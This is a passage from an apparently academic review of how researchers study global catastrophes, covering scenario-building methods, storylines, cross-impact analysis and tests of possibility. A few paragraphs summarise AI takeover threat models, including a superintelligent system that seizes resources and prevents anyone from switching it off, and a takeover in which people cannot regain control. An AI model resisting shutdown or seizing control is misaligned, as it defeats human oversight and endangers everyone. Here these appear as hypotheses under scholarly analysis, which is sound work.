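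Researchers don't even know which risks exist. Currie calls this second-order uncertainty, and it includes not knowing which research questions will be fruitful.

The last obstacle is public attention. Stories about human extinction appeal to journalists and film-makers, and researchers in a young science will get many things wrong. Officials may act rashly on their early findings, or stop listening after several false alarms. Currie also draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect or mismanage a danger because it is rare. They have no memory of such an event, and their concern can fall as the number of victims rises. Legal penalties may not motivate anyone either, since the institutions that impose them would probably break down in the catastrophe.

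### Hot and cold searches

Currie describes research as a search through a space of possible solutions. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through options close to the ones they know. In a hot search, they jump to distant options, including some that have failed before. The names come from molecules, which move faster and more erratically when hot.

How distant a solution is depends on the researcher's priors. Asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7, most people say 9, the result of a cold search. But the next number could be 11, if the series is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, if it gives the decimal digits of 359/2645. Currie defines a person as more creative the more likely they are to try solutions distant from their priors. He takes the idea partly from experiments by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, in which adults generally solved problems more efficiently than young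 children, but the children did better when the solution depended on an unusual pattern.

A scientific community can be creative even if its members are not. Cautious researchers who start from very different assumptions may explore many possibilities as a group. Adventurous researchers may learn little together if they lose track of what they have tried. Kevin Zollman has modelled scientists who repeatedly choose between two options without knowing which is better. In his model, the group is less likely to settle on one option too early if its members see less of one another's results.

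Palaeontology offers an example of how a field can become more creative. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups, and this division shaped the questions they asked about early dinosaurs. In 2017 Baron and colleagues published a family tree with a different basic division. Critics reanalysed the evidence and recovered the old tree, but Baron's team replied that the evidence was too weak to distinguish the two trees statistically. The question remained open, and researchers could now pursue hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

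Currie doesn't think hot searches are better in general. A cold search is efficient if good solutions are probably close to familiar ideas. But if researchers know so little that a distant idea is as likely to be good as a familiar one, a cold search is no safer. He thinks researchers studying existential risk often know this little.

### Why scientists play safe

Currie builds on an argument by the philosopher Kyle Stanford to explain why scientists mostly search cold. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs and publications and, since the Second World War, for much of their funding. Funders usually want explicit goals and likely results, which makes open-ended research hard to fund. The head of a large laboratory who pursues an unorthodox idea also risks the careers of the junior staff. Only 3 to 4% of PhD students in the United Kingdom will get a permanent university post, so few beginners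 can risk an unusual project. Work that crosses disciplines tends to appear in less prestigious journals, and a scientist can lose standing just by taking a radical idea seriously.

These pressures also discourage warnings. A scientist who says publicly that a new technology is dangerous may drive money and recruits away from their own field.

Currie calls a scientific community well adapted if its incentives promote the results people want from it, given its epistemic situation. He contrasts this with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of "well-ordered" science, which concerns whether scientists pursue the right questions at an acceptable cost. A government might rightly decide to fund research on engineered pandemics and still learn little if the researchers' careers depended on quick, predictable results.

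Currie describes the case for science being conservative as informal, and he does not measure how conservative it is. Bird suggests almost the opposite in *The tension between creativity and truth*, arguing that science values creativity too highly at the expense of truth. His evidence is the replication crisis, in which other scientists repeated many published studies and did not get the same results. Currie and Bird could both be right, because a scientist who runs a standard experiment and reports a surprising but false result has searched cold in Currie's sense while still benefiting from a preference for novel results. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, Schneider (2020) doubts how widely Currie's account applies and concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of research.

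Currie is cautious about reforms. He mentions grants from the US National Science Foundation for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any result that reviewers judge methodologically sound. But he warns that experiments with incentives put individual scientists' livelihoods at risk, and says fairness may require safety nets.

### What researchers can borrow from palaeontology

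Currie suggests treating the study of existential risk as a "crisis discipline", a term the biologist Michael Soulé applied to conservation biology in 1985. Conservation biologists want to preserve species as well as understand them, so they work with vets and land managers. They may also have to recommend a plan before they are comfortable with the theory or evidence behind it.

Currie turns to palaeontology, geology and archaeology for methods that work when evidence is scarce. These fields have an obvious handicap because they study past events, which nobody can directly observe or manipulate. Physicists cannot directly observe electrons either, but they can manipulate them. Miyake's review of *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Currie's book on the historical sciences, takes this comparison from the philosopher Derek Turner.

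Currie thinks that historical scientists succeed largely because they speculate. They build stories and scenarios in which hypotheses about the past bear on one another, rather than only matching each hypothesis to its own fossil or pot shard. *In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny, 2017) explains that such a story often joins comparatively well-established events with more speculative causal links. Suppose archaeologists know that a town emptied and that its people's pottery later appears further north. If someone proposes that drought drove the people out, others can look for signs of drought in lake sediments of the right date, a test that neither known event would have suggested alone.

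Historical scientists also build tools and models for the particular case instead of relying on general-purpose ones, and they take evidence from wherever they can find it. Currie calls them "methodological omnivores". They study unique events using partial analogies, comparing different parts of an event with different precedents. For the solar flare, the 2010 closure of European airspace after an Icelandic eruption could stand in for some of the disruption to transport, and a large regional power cut for some of the disruption to hospitals.

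Research of this kind can still be systematic. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give the example of Denkenberger and Wade, who assessed the range of possible ways to reduce the harm from super-eruptions, many of them ambitious and untested.

Currie does not describe the aim of this science as modal understanding, and he asks for something somewhat different. A community could explore a wide range of scenarios without learning which are really possible. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to aiming at modal understanding. It calls for maps of possible futures and the points where they diverge, to show where a system is fragile and where it is resilient. But it proposes making these maps by combining large amounts of data with theories of abrupt change, an approach its author is developing at an observatory for financial crises. Financial crises have happened many times, so it is unclear how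 well the approach would work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Looking at one hazard at a time

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* makes a different criticism, that most books and papers on existential risk take a short list of hazards, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI, and ask only whether each could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also consider how vulnerable and exposed people are, and what harm the response itself may do. A fairly small volcanic eruption, for example, could be catastrophic if its effects spread through critical infrastructure.

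Hazards can also combine. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would return rapidly, on top of the first disaster. The spraying may not look like a global catastrophic threat in itself, so a researcher who assessed it separately from the war could miss this danger. Cremer and Kemp would therefore ask how much something adds to the likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, and by which plausible pathways, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. Answering that requires scenarios to trace the pathways, but also some judgement of likelihood to estimate how much the hazard adds.

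*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the simpler approach is incomplete rather than wrong. That seems fair, since researchers have to work out how a solar flare affects satellites before they can study how losing those satellites affects trade.

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of treating new technology as inevitable, so that researchers seldom consider stopping a dangerous technology. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 international convention seems to have curtailed further research. In Currie's terms, researchers who assume that nobody can stop a technology leave a large region of the solution space unexplored.

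They also criticize expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Bostrom once supposed a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future, which makes 10⁵² expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³² lives. Even if that reduction were a trillion times too high, the result would still far exceed the number of people alive today. The size of the imagined future determines the result, and evidence about the risk has little effect on it.

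The same reasoning leads to a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but if it has any chance of being true, the expected value may favour handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold of probability or plausibility below which the field would not spend its resources on a risk. But researchers would then need a way to tell which stories are plausible, and Cremer and Kemp do not develop one.

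They accept that imagining routes to extinction takes creativity, but they want methods that need as little speculation as possible. They argue that AI often ranks above climate change because fewer facts are known about AI, so people can tell a story about it that seems more complete. This is a difficulty for Currie's proposal, since a scenario may be coherent because there is little evidence to constrain it.

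### Creative search and chaotic search

Currie admits that his account does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. By his definition, a researcher who drew hypotheses out of a hat would be highly creative. He suggests that looking at how researchers revise their priors as they go might help, but he does not develop the idea.

Currie gives a fuller answer in *Science & Speculation* (2021). He observes that philosophers have usually defined speculation by its lack of supporting evidence, which does not help distinguish productive speculation from egregious speculation. He would judge it by the function it serves. On this view, a flare scenario is useful if it leads the operators of a power grid to test a component they had overlooked, even if much of the scenario is guesswork. A scenario that suggests no test, precaution or further question is much harder to defend. This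 is a better standard than distance from one's priors, but meeting it does not show that a scenario is possible, because people can also learn something useful from an impossible one.

The analogy with palaeontology also has weaknesses. A new fossil may refute a claim about an extinct animal, but a catastrophe that might happen in 2060 has left no remains to check claims against. The dinosaurs had only one history, so evidence for one account of it counts against rival accounts, whereas evidence that one catastrophe could happen does not rule out others.

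Historical scientists don't depend only on the traces that past events leave. *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (Currie 2019) distinguishes trace evidence from other kinds, and other kinds are also available for future events. McGraw and colleagues, for example, used a climate model to study the cooling after a super-eruption. Researchers studying future events can also intervene in the systems concerned, which they can't do with past events. Engineers can switch off satellite navigation in an exercise and see what stops working. But testing each step separately doesn't show how the steps would interact, and in a wild system the interactions cause much of the difficulty. The methods of the historical sciences therefore seem better suited to finding hypotheses about future catastrophes than to confirming a whole scenario.

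### The charge that speculation misleads

Critics of AI scenarios worry more about their effect on the public and governments than about how researchers might confirm them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many compared AI with humans as though the two were rivals, and a considerable number defined dangerous AI by consciousness or other inner states that outsiders cannot observe. Calculations of probabilities and thresholds were common, and the reviewers think these made speculation seem precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. The reviewers argue that such scenarios already influence legislation and distract from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies.

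Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is harsher and traces much speculation about AI to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and commercial interests. These origins do not make the scenarios false, but Grba also says that science fiction can limit people's thinking by making certain ideas standard whether or not they are valid. If he is right, another story about a machine that suddenly becomes superintelligent and seizes power is a cold search in Currie's sense, even if it sounds wild, and more creativity would be part of the remedy.

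Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh answered an earlier version of the complaint from researchers who had studied the risks of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme. They agreed that too strong a focus on some risks can blind people to others, but denied that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. They added that work on AI in the near term may help to avoid dangers in the longer term. Bareis and colleagues insist that politicians and the public have limited attention, so any time spent on one possible future is taken from something else. Neither side measures how much attention AI scenarios take from other problems.

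Public alarm is not always harmful. In a conference talk, Currie gave the example of a walker who comes too close to a cliff edge and steps back out of justified fear. The example assumes that the danger is real, which critics of the AI scenarios doubt.

Bareis and colleagues say that speculation can free people from habits of thought, but that scenarios meant to guide action should start from firm premises about the real world, such as competition between countries over chips or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few companies. Currie and Sterelny describe a similar approach in historical work, where speculative links join well-established events.

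Their review gives weaker support to the claim that the dangers are unreal. The search for papers ended in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, even though the reviewers cite an earlier finding that these dominate the debate. They call the scenarios "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures, yet also say that nobody can prove or disprove them. If a paper ignores the supply of chips, its argument has a gap, but that doesn't show that a shortage of chips would prevent the catastrophe.

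## How are scenarios built, and how do they relate to one another?

Grba complains that science fiction has made certain ideas about AI standard, and the complaint applies to other hazards too. A writer with no method will tend to retell a familiar story. Planners, climate scientists and disaster researchers have developed methods that start instead from a pair of uncertainties, a table of influences, a physical process or a real disaster.

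### Two uncertainties and four futures

Planners in business and government often use the two-axis method. They start with a decision, such as how much grain a country should store, and list the forces that could affect it. From these they pick two that are both very important and hard to predict. Each becomes an axis with two ends, and crossing the axes gives four combinations. The planners write a story for each one, ask how the decision would turn out in it, and note which early events would distinguish it from the others.

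For grain storage after a large eruption, one axis might be whether the cooling is mild or severe, and the other whether exporting countries keep trading or close their borders. A planner who considered only temperature would miss the scenario in which cooling is mild but closed borders leave people hungry, even though the world still grows nearly enough food.

But two axes cannot represent a third uncertainty, such as an outbreak of disease in the same year. The axes may also depend on each other. Severe cooling gives exporters more reason to close their borders, so the corner with severe cooling and free trade may describe something that would never happen, and the method includes no test for this. Adding factors quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten factors with two states each give 1,024 combinations.

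### Keeping the combinations that fit together

Cross-impact balance is a way to filter a large number of combinations. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, for example from −3 to +3. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, gives the rule. In a scenario z, the support for state l of factor j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every factor i other than j,

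where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario and C is the experts' score for its influence on l. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has more support than the one in the scenario.

Suppose a scenario combines a failed harvest, open borders and calm cities. The experts think that a failed harvest pushes exporters towards closing their borders (+2 for closed, −2 for open) and that calm cities push them the other way (−1 for closed, +1 for open). Closed borders have a total support of 1 and open borders have −1, so the analysts discard the scenario, which has open borders. If the experts had scored the effect of the harvest as 1 instead of 2, both states would have had a support of 0, and open borders would have passed because ties count as consistent. One point can therefore decide whether planners consider a future in which trade survives a failed harvest.

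A scenario is consistent in this sense if it agrees with the experts' beliefs about influences. If those beliefs are wrong, the consistency check can accept impossible scenarios or reject possible ones. Ross also reports a criticism that consistency rules sometimes admit very few scenarios or none.

Ross adds a way to follow scenarios through time and separate the reasons they turn out differently. The test case was a transition away from fossil fuels, described by 15 factors with three possible states each, which allow about 14 million combinations. Ross simulated 500 pathways for each set-up. One set-up applied an unusually strong shock in a single period. Another represented different kinds of world by using different score tables and shocks of different strengths. A third drew the scores at random around the experts' estimates, with a wider spread in later periods. The last applied only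 random disturbances, for comparison.

Pathways almost never ended in high emissions unless Ross treated the scores as uncertain, in which case 2.8% did. That figure depends on how widely Ross let the scores vary, so it is not the probability of high emissions. But analysts who relied on the central scores would probably have overlooked this outcome.

Ross also measures how inconsistent each step of a pathway is. This could matter for catastrophes, which may pass through conditions that cannot last, such as open borders in the first weeks of a famine. A filter that kept only stable combinations would remove these conditions. In the set-up with the single strong shock, an average of 43% of periods were inconsistent, partly because Ross limited how far the simulation could adjust within each period.

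These results have weak support because the scores came from expert panels simulated by an AI system. Ross warns against treating such pathways as a quantitative analysis of how the real world adjusts. The method also cannot reveal factors missing from the list.

A cross-impact table also doesn't explicitly represent people's plans. Whether one government bans grain exports depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. The political scientist Amos Perlmutter and the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed scenario bundle analysis for such situations. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) divides the method into two layers. The first is a database of the actors, their coalitions, beliefs, aims, fears and options, and events outside their control. From this, analysts build the second layer, trees of the moves that could follow. They work backwards from the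 last move, using each actor's ranking of the outcomes, to find the path that rational actors would take. They then compare it with the path they themselves consider most likely.

Analysts don't need exact payoffs or probabilities for this. In the grain example, they might find that every government would prefer open trade but closes its borders for fear that the others will do so first. A critic could then dispute a particular assumption, such as that one government fears unrest. But the experts' judgements about what a government fears may be no better founded than the probabilities they replace.

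### Storylines in climate science

Climate scientists often have better evidence about causes than about probabilities. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach that uses this causal evidence. A storyline is a physically consistent account of a past or plausible future event, with no probability assigned in advance. According to the World Climate Research Programme (2019), researchers may start from a type of event that does great harm or from a dangerous physical process such as a tipping point. They build storylines differently for different purposes (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines*).

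In October 2011 a cold front brought heavy snow to the Swiss Alps. Two days later a warm front arrived with a narrow band of very moist air, and heavy rain fell on melting snow. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters had not expected this, because their models did not capture a local air circulation that concentrated the rain on one side of a valley.

Researchers can make a storyline about the future by keeping the same pattern of winds and warming the air. Warmer air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Floods of this kind would probably become less common in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground absorbs less water. But winter snow is colder and needs more heat to melt, which could reduce the flooding. Other scientists can check each of these links separately.

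Shepherd and colleagues also use storylines to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Theory, observations and models largely agree about the effects of added heat and moisture, but models differ on how winds and storm tracks will change. Averaging the models can produce a weak change that none of them predicts. Researchers can instead fix the amount of global warming and write a storyline for each plausible change in winds and storm tracks.

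*Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment* builds its storylines from two drivers, the extra warming of the tropics and the strength of the polar vortex, a ring of winds high above the Arctic. Mediterranean winters dry the most and central Europe becomes windiest in the storyline where the tropics warm strongly and the vortex strengthens. The difference between the storylines is as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming. The storylines resemble a two-axis matrix, but the axes come from physical research instead of a discussion among planners.

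Planners can also begin with a decision and work backwards. Water managers on the Upper Colorado River helped researchers write storylines, including a hotter and drier one in which dust, beetles and wildfires affected the land that feeds the river. They chose climates within the range models already produced, which made the stories credible but excluded anything the models had missed. Dutch planners were bolder about sea level, working out separately how each contribution to its rise might develop under extreme warming. When later research gave higher figures, the government's Delta Programme commissioned a new study of what these would mean for the country's safety.

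Good storylines do not guarantee action. From 1995 on, studies of hypothetical storms showed that parts of New York's subway could flood. In 2009 the city nevertheless opened a station at South Ferry that cost about $550 million and had no substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But the transit authority had removed signalling equipment from vulnerable tunnels before the storm, and Shepherd and colleagues think this may be why most of the subway was running again within a week instead of a month.

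### Making a real disaster worse

The San Fernando earthquake killed 64 people in California in 1971. It also damaged the top 30 feet of the Van Norman dam, whose reservoir was about half full. A year earlier the reservoir had been nearly full, and one study estimated that a dam failure then could have killed between 71,600 and 123,400 people. In *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, Lin and colleagues (2020) use this near miss to show how much a record of actual deaths can leave out. Psychologists call thoughts about how an event could have gone worse "downward counterfactuals", and Lin and colleagues base a search method on them.

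1. Choose a real event and record its circumstances and the harm it did.
2. Decide which circumstances may change, and by how much.
3. Decide when the search will stop, for example when the event exceeds a safety standard.
4. Change a circumstance, such as the time or place.
5. Keep the change only if it makes the harm worse.
6. Repeat the last two steps until the search reaches the stopping point.

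They applied this to the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, which coincided with a typhoon. Using a model of how ash spreads, they simulated the eruption happening several days earlier, before the typhoon arrived. In the simulation, the ash at Singapore's airport, more than 2,000 kilometres away, reached over five times the limit for safe flying. Few people would have expected the eruption to be worse for Singapore without the typhoon.

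Another of their searches is weaker evidence of what could happen. They moved a small earthquake in Malaysia closer to Singapore in three steps, until the shaking exceeded the city's building standard. This shows that such an earthquake could damage the city. But so little is known about earthquakes on that tectonic plate that they allowed this one to occur anywhere on it. The search therefore could not show that one can happen beneath Singapore.

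Jehn (2024), in *Counterfactual catastrophes*, recommends the "minimal rewrite rule" from work on alternative histories by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. Writers who follow it change history only as much as the question requires, and keep to established facts and normal cause and effect. Jehn also describes a method by Gordon Woo, who asks how an event could have been, say, 10% worse, looks for a plausible route, and then raises the percentage. This could show how severe an event must be before the main source of harm changes. For example, drowning might cause most deaths in a flood until the flood is large enough for disease and hunger to cause more.

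Jehn had not seen anyone apply storylines directly to a global catastrophe. Doing so under the minimal rewrite rule would be difficult, because the real event would be far smaller than the imagined one, and every change would take the story further from the record. Climate scientists can also start from simulated events. In *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times*, Finkel and O'Gorman (2026) study a technique that makes small changes to a moderate simulated event to turn it into a severe one. They want to improve statistics on extremes, so the same kind of search can also help people estimate probabilities.

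### How much to leave open

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, even though readers often find the longer version more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that each detail is 80% likely given the ones before it. A story with three details then has a probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51, and adding two more lowers it to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Writers therefore have a reason to leave some details unspecified. The scenario "A large eruption in the tropics reduces harvests for two years, and exporters hold back grain" covers eruptions in Indonesia or Ecuador, in April or October, and comes true if any of the many detailed stories that fit it does.

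Ambiguity also has drawbacks. McGraw and colleagues could test the claim that an eruption would cool the world by 8 °C, but the claim that one might somehow disrupt the food system is too vague to test or to help a government decide how much grain to store.

A sensible compromise is to leave open the details that would not change what the reader does. Someone planning a grain reserve hardly needs to know which volcano erupts, but it may matter a great deal whether the eruption comes before or after planting. An airport manager in Singapore would need to know the volcano's location and the wind direction.

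### How one scenario affects another

Planners usually have to consider many scenarios, and the connections between them affect what is worth doing. Two scenarios may share a cause. For example, a solar storm could damage power grids and satellites at the same time, so a planner who treats a blackout and the loss of satellites as independent will underestimate the chance of facing both.

In a cascade, one disaster causes another. In *Systemic cascading and compound risks*, ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, gives the example of an earthquake or landslide that sets off a huge tsunami, which destroys many ports. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* argues that a small change to a past event can push a system over a tipping point into a cascade. No databases exist of disasters in which natural hazards and human factors made each other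 worse, so researchers have little to compare such scenarios with.

One scenario may also be a precondition of another. For example, Cremer and Kemp describe rapid warming after governments stop spraying reflective particles. This can happen only if governments have started spraying them. Removing a precondition prevents every scenario that depends on it, though it may mean giving up something useful.

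Some scenarios exclude each other. The same eruption cannot cool the world by both 1 °C and 5 °C, so evidence for one version counts against the other. Other scenarios, such as an eruption and a pandemic, can both happen, and a government that prepares for one may have to deal with both.

Scenarios with unrelated causes may share a point of failure, a system whose breakdown causes much of the harm in each. Lists that sort catastrophes by cause tend to obscure these shared points of failure.

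### Sorting catastrophes by how they do harm

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In an asteroid strike, the critical system is food production, the mechanism is dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

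The critical systems range from physical conditions and the cells of the body to ecosystems and technology. Avin and colleagues sort the spreading mechanisms into global natural processes, human-built networks, and replicators, which copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Failures may occur in individuals, relations between people, institutions, or beyond any single institution.

Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways to produce food without sunlight may therefore deserve more attention than any one of these hazards would justify by itself. They think a measure's priority also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities involved, not only on how many risks it addresses.

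Scenarios that involve the same systems and mechanisms can still need different kinds of prevention. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory released a virus by accident. Better monitoring of animal diseases would not prevent the laboratory accident. Avin and colleagues left these failures out of their table of systems and mechanisms because including them would split each scenario into many smaller ones.

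Researchers can also search systematically for new scenarios by looking for combinations of system and mechanism that no known scenario covers. Some of these combinations may be impossible, and the method would miss any hazard outside its categories.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a different division from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

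The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as the location of those buildings in an earthquake zone. The formula means that a planner can reduce the risk by acting on any of the three, unless the hazard is so large that nothing could withstand it. Nobody is expected to put numbers into it.

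Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a system to deflect asteroids. Others are side effects of things people have built. Liu and colleagues mention centralised and uniform power grids, which leave society vulnerable to solar flares, and dependence on a few staple crops. Governments create others on purpose. A state may keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning to deter an attack, although a false alarm could then start a war.

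Liu and colleagues call catastrophes that grow out of fairly small hazards "boring apocalypses" and think researchers have neglected them. They do not always distinguish clearly between vulnerability and exposure, though noticing a weakness probably matters more to a planner than classifying it. For example, they count the uniformity of power grids as a vulnerability but tend to count shared global infrastructure, such as the internet and energy markets, as exposure.

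### Sudden and gradual catastrophes from AI

The same attention to vulnerability leads to a different kind of AI scenario. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. In the usual decisive scenario, people give a superintelligent system a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips. The system acquires resources and prevents anyone from switching it off, because both help it make more paperclips, and humanity dies out as a result.

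In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI has spread disinformation, enabled mass surveillance, made computer networks insecure and eliminated many jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

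The decisive and accumulative accounts differ in where the damage comes from, how it spreads and how fast. In the decisive account, a single system reaches almost everything. In the accumulative account, many systems each damage part of society, and the effects reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh would therefore combine central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that watch for harms building up in different sectors.

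One objection to the accumulative account is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that damage would spread, but not that it would be permanent, as the definition of existential risk requires. The account is therefore easier to defend for global catastrophes than for existential ones.

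Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring and simulation could make it manageable, but these tools do not yet exist in the form the argument requires. The 2040 story is one of many that would fit the accumulative hypothesis. Showing that the cyberattack was impossible would refute the story but not the hypothesis, so ambiguity again makes the broader claim harder to test.

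Both kinds of catastrophe could happen, and one could make the other more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest that disruption from ordinary AI could damage international cooperation so badly that governments would be less able to deal with other existential risks. Such a government might fail to stop a dangerous superintelligent system that it could have stopped ten years earlier.

### An eruption, a solar storm and a pandemic

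Planners can use a point of failure common to several scenarios. For example, a country might worry about a large volcanic eruption abroad, a severe solar storm and a pandemic. These have unrelated causes, but all three could affect its power and food supplies.

| | Power supply | Food production | Food distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption | Ash damages lines near the volcano | Cold summers reduce harvests | Exporters close their borders |
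| Solar storm | Currents in long lines damage transformers | Irrigation and fertiliser plants stop | Fuel pumps and cold stores stop |
| Pandemic | Operators and repair crews fall ill | Crops go unharvested | Drivers and port workers fall ill |

Spare transformers would help mainly after the solar storm, cold-tolerant crops mainly after the eruption, and protective equipment mainly in the pandemic. A local food reserve would help in all three scenarios, because food distribution fails in each. A planner who studied each hazard separately might reject the reserve as too expensive each time.

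The size of the reserve still depends on the scenarios. Suppose it holds enough to feed the country for 30 days. A solar storm that stops all deliveries for three weeks would use up 21 days of food. A pandemic that cuts deliveries by a quarter for 60 days would use up 15. An eruption that reduces the food supply by 10% for two years would create a shortage equal to 73 days of normal consumption, and the reserve would cover less than half of it. If the solar storm struck during the pandemic, the country would need 21 days of food for the storm and almost 10 more for the other 39 days of the pandemic. It would run slightly short, even though the reserve would cover either disaster alone.

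The connection between power and food also affects what the country should store. Frozen food would spoil in a long blackout, and whole grain would be of limited use if every mill needed electricity from the grid. The country could keep dry food in many places and give some of the mills their own generators and fuel. If it kept everything in one refrigerated warehouse, the reserve would become another common point of failure.

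## How can anyone know that a catastrophe is possible?

A country that stores food in case of a solar storm assumes that a storm could stop its deliveries. This assumption is easy to defend because solar storms have damaged power grids before. A similar assumption is much harder to defend for events that have never happened on any scale, and people who argue about such events often mean different things by "could".

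### "We can't rule it out" and "it can happen"

Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff, two of the editors of *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025), distinguish epistemic possibility, which depends on what people know, from objective possibility, which depends on what the world is like. In ordinary English, "could" can mean either.

Suppose virologists find a new virus in bats, and nobody has tested whether it can enter human cells. A health minister asks whether it could cause a pandemic. The virologists reply that they can't rule it out, and the minister announces that bats are carrying a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The virologists meant that they hadn't done the tests, but the minister made a claim about the virus itself, which is true only if a protein on its surface fits a molecule on human cells. If the protein doesn't fit, the minister was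 wrong, although the virologists were right. The minister would make the same mistake in reverse if he heard that there was no evidence of danger to humans and declared the virus harmless.

On the usual definition, something is epistemically possible if nothing anyone knows rules it out, so people can keep a danger "possible" by declining to investigate it. Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, objects to deriving possibility from ignorance. Nothing anyone knows rules out wizards who live on magic mountains in a universe cut off from ours. Before anyone had seen the far side of the moon, nothing ruled out mountains there either, so both were epistemically possible. But astronomers had good evidence for the lunar mountains, because they could see mountains on the near side and knew something about how they form.

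### Betz's dilemma about the worst case

If scientists can't say how probable the outcomes of climate change are, they might still report the range of possible outcomes, including the worst. The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that they then face a dilemma about which outcomes to include.

Under "modal inductivism", scientists include a scenario only after someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge. In climate science this usually means that a model has produced it, so the range of scenarios omits dangers that the models represent badly. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would hardly have qualified around 2010, because the circulation was too stable in the leading models.

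Under "modal falsificationism", scientists list every describable scenario as possible until someone shows that it is impossible. A three-metre rise in sea level by 2100 goes on the list, followed by four, five and six metres, until someone finds a reason why the sea can't rise that far. For many hazards nobody has found such a reason, so the list has no end.

In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, Betz called modal falsificationism the sounder of the two. He accepted that climate scientists could find no firm upper limit on future warming, but he didn't count this against the method. He concluded that governments should cut emissions even more drastically than anyone was then proposing. A critic could reply that if every unrefuted disaster counts, so do those that drastic cuts might cause, such as an economic collapse that leads to war.

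Betz distinguishes scenarios that have been shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those that have been shown to be inconsistent with it, and those that have been described but not shown to be either. Scientists who report which kind a scenario is won't present an untested idea as an established possibility. Betz also thinks that in some fields computer simulations may be more useful for inventing scenarios than for strictly testing them.

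This makes reports about worst cases more honest. But many of the catastrophes that people argue about most have not been shown to be either possible or impossible, and a government still needs a way to decide which of those deserve its attention.

### Ice cliffs and an AI takeover

Philosophers have proposed several tests for possibility, and two unsettled cases show how much the choice of test matters. One is the collapse of Antarctica's tall ice cliffs by 2100. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it may expose such a cliff. If the cliff falls and exposes a taller one behind it, the retreat could sustain itself. The other is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot regain it. This scenario is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which systems take over, when or how.

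On the standard test, a claim is epistemically possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it. Both cases pass this test, but so does almost everything else. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who has built a world in Minecraft on a computer with no internet connection. The child suspects that a neighbour of the same age hacks into it at night, improves the graphics and puts everything back before anyone looks. Nothing the child knows about hacking excludes this. Katzav thinks that people who reasoned from such possibilities would have far too many to consider, and might consider none that could actually happen.

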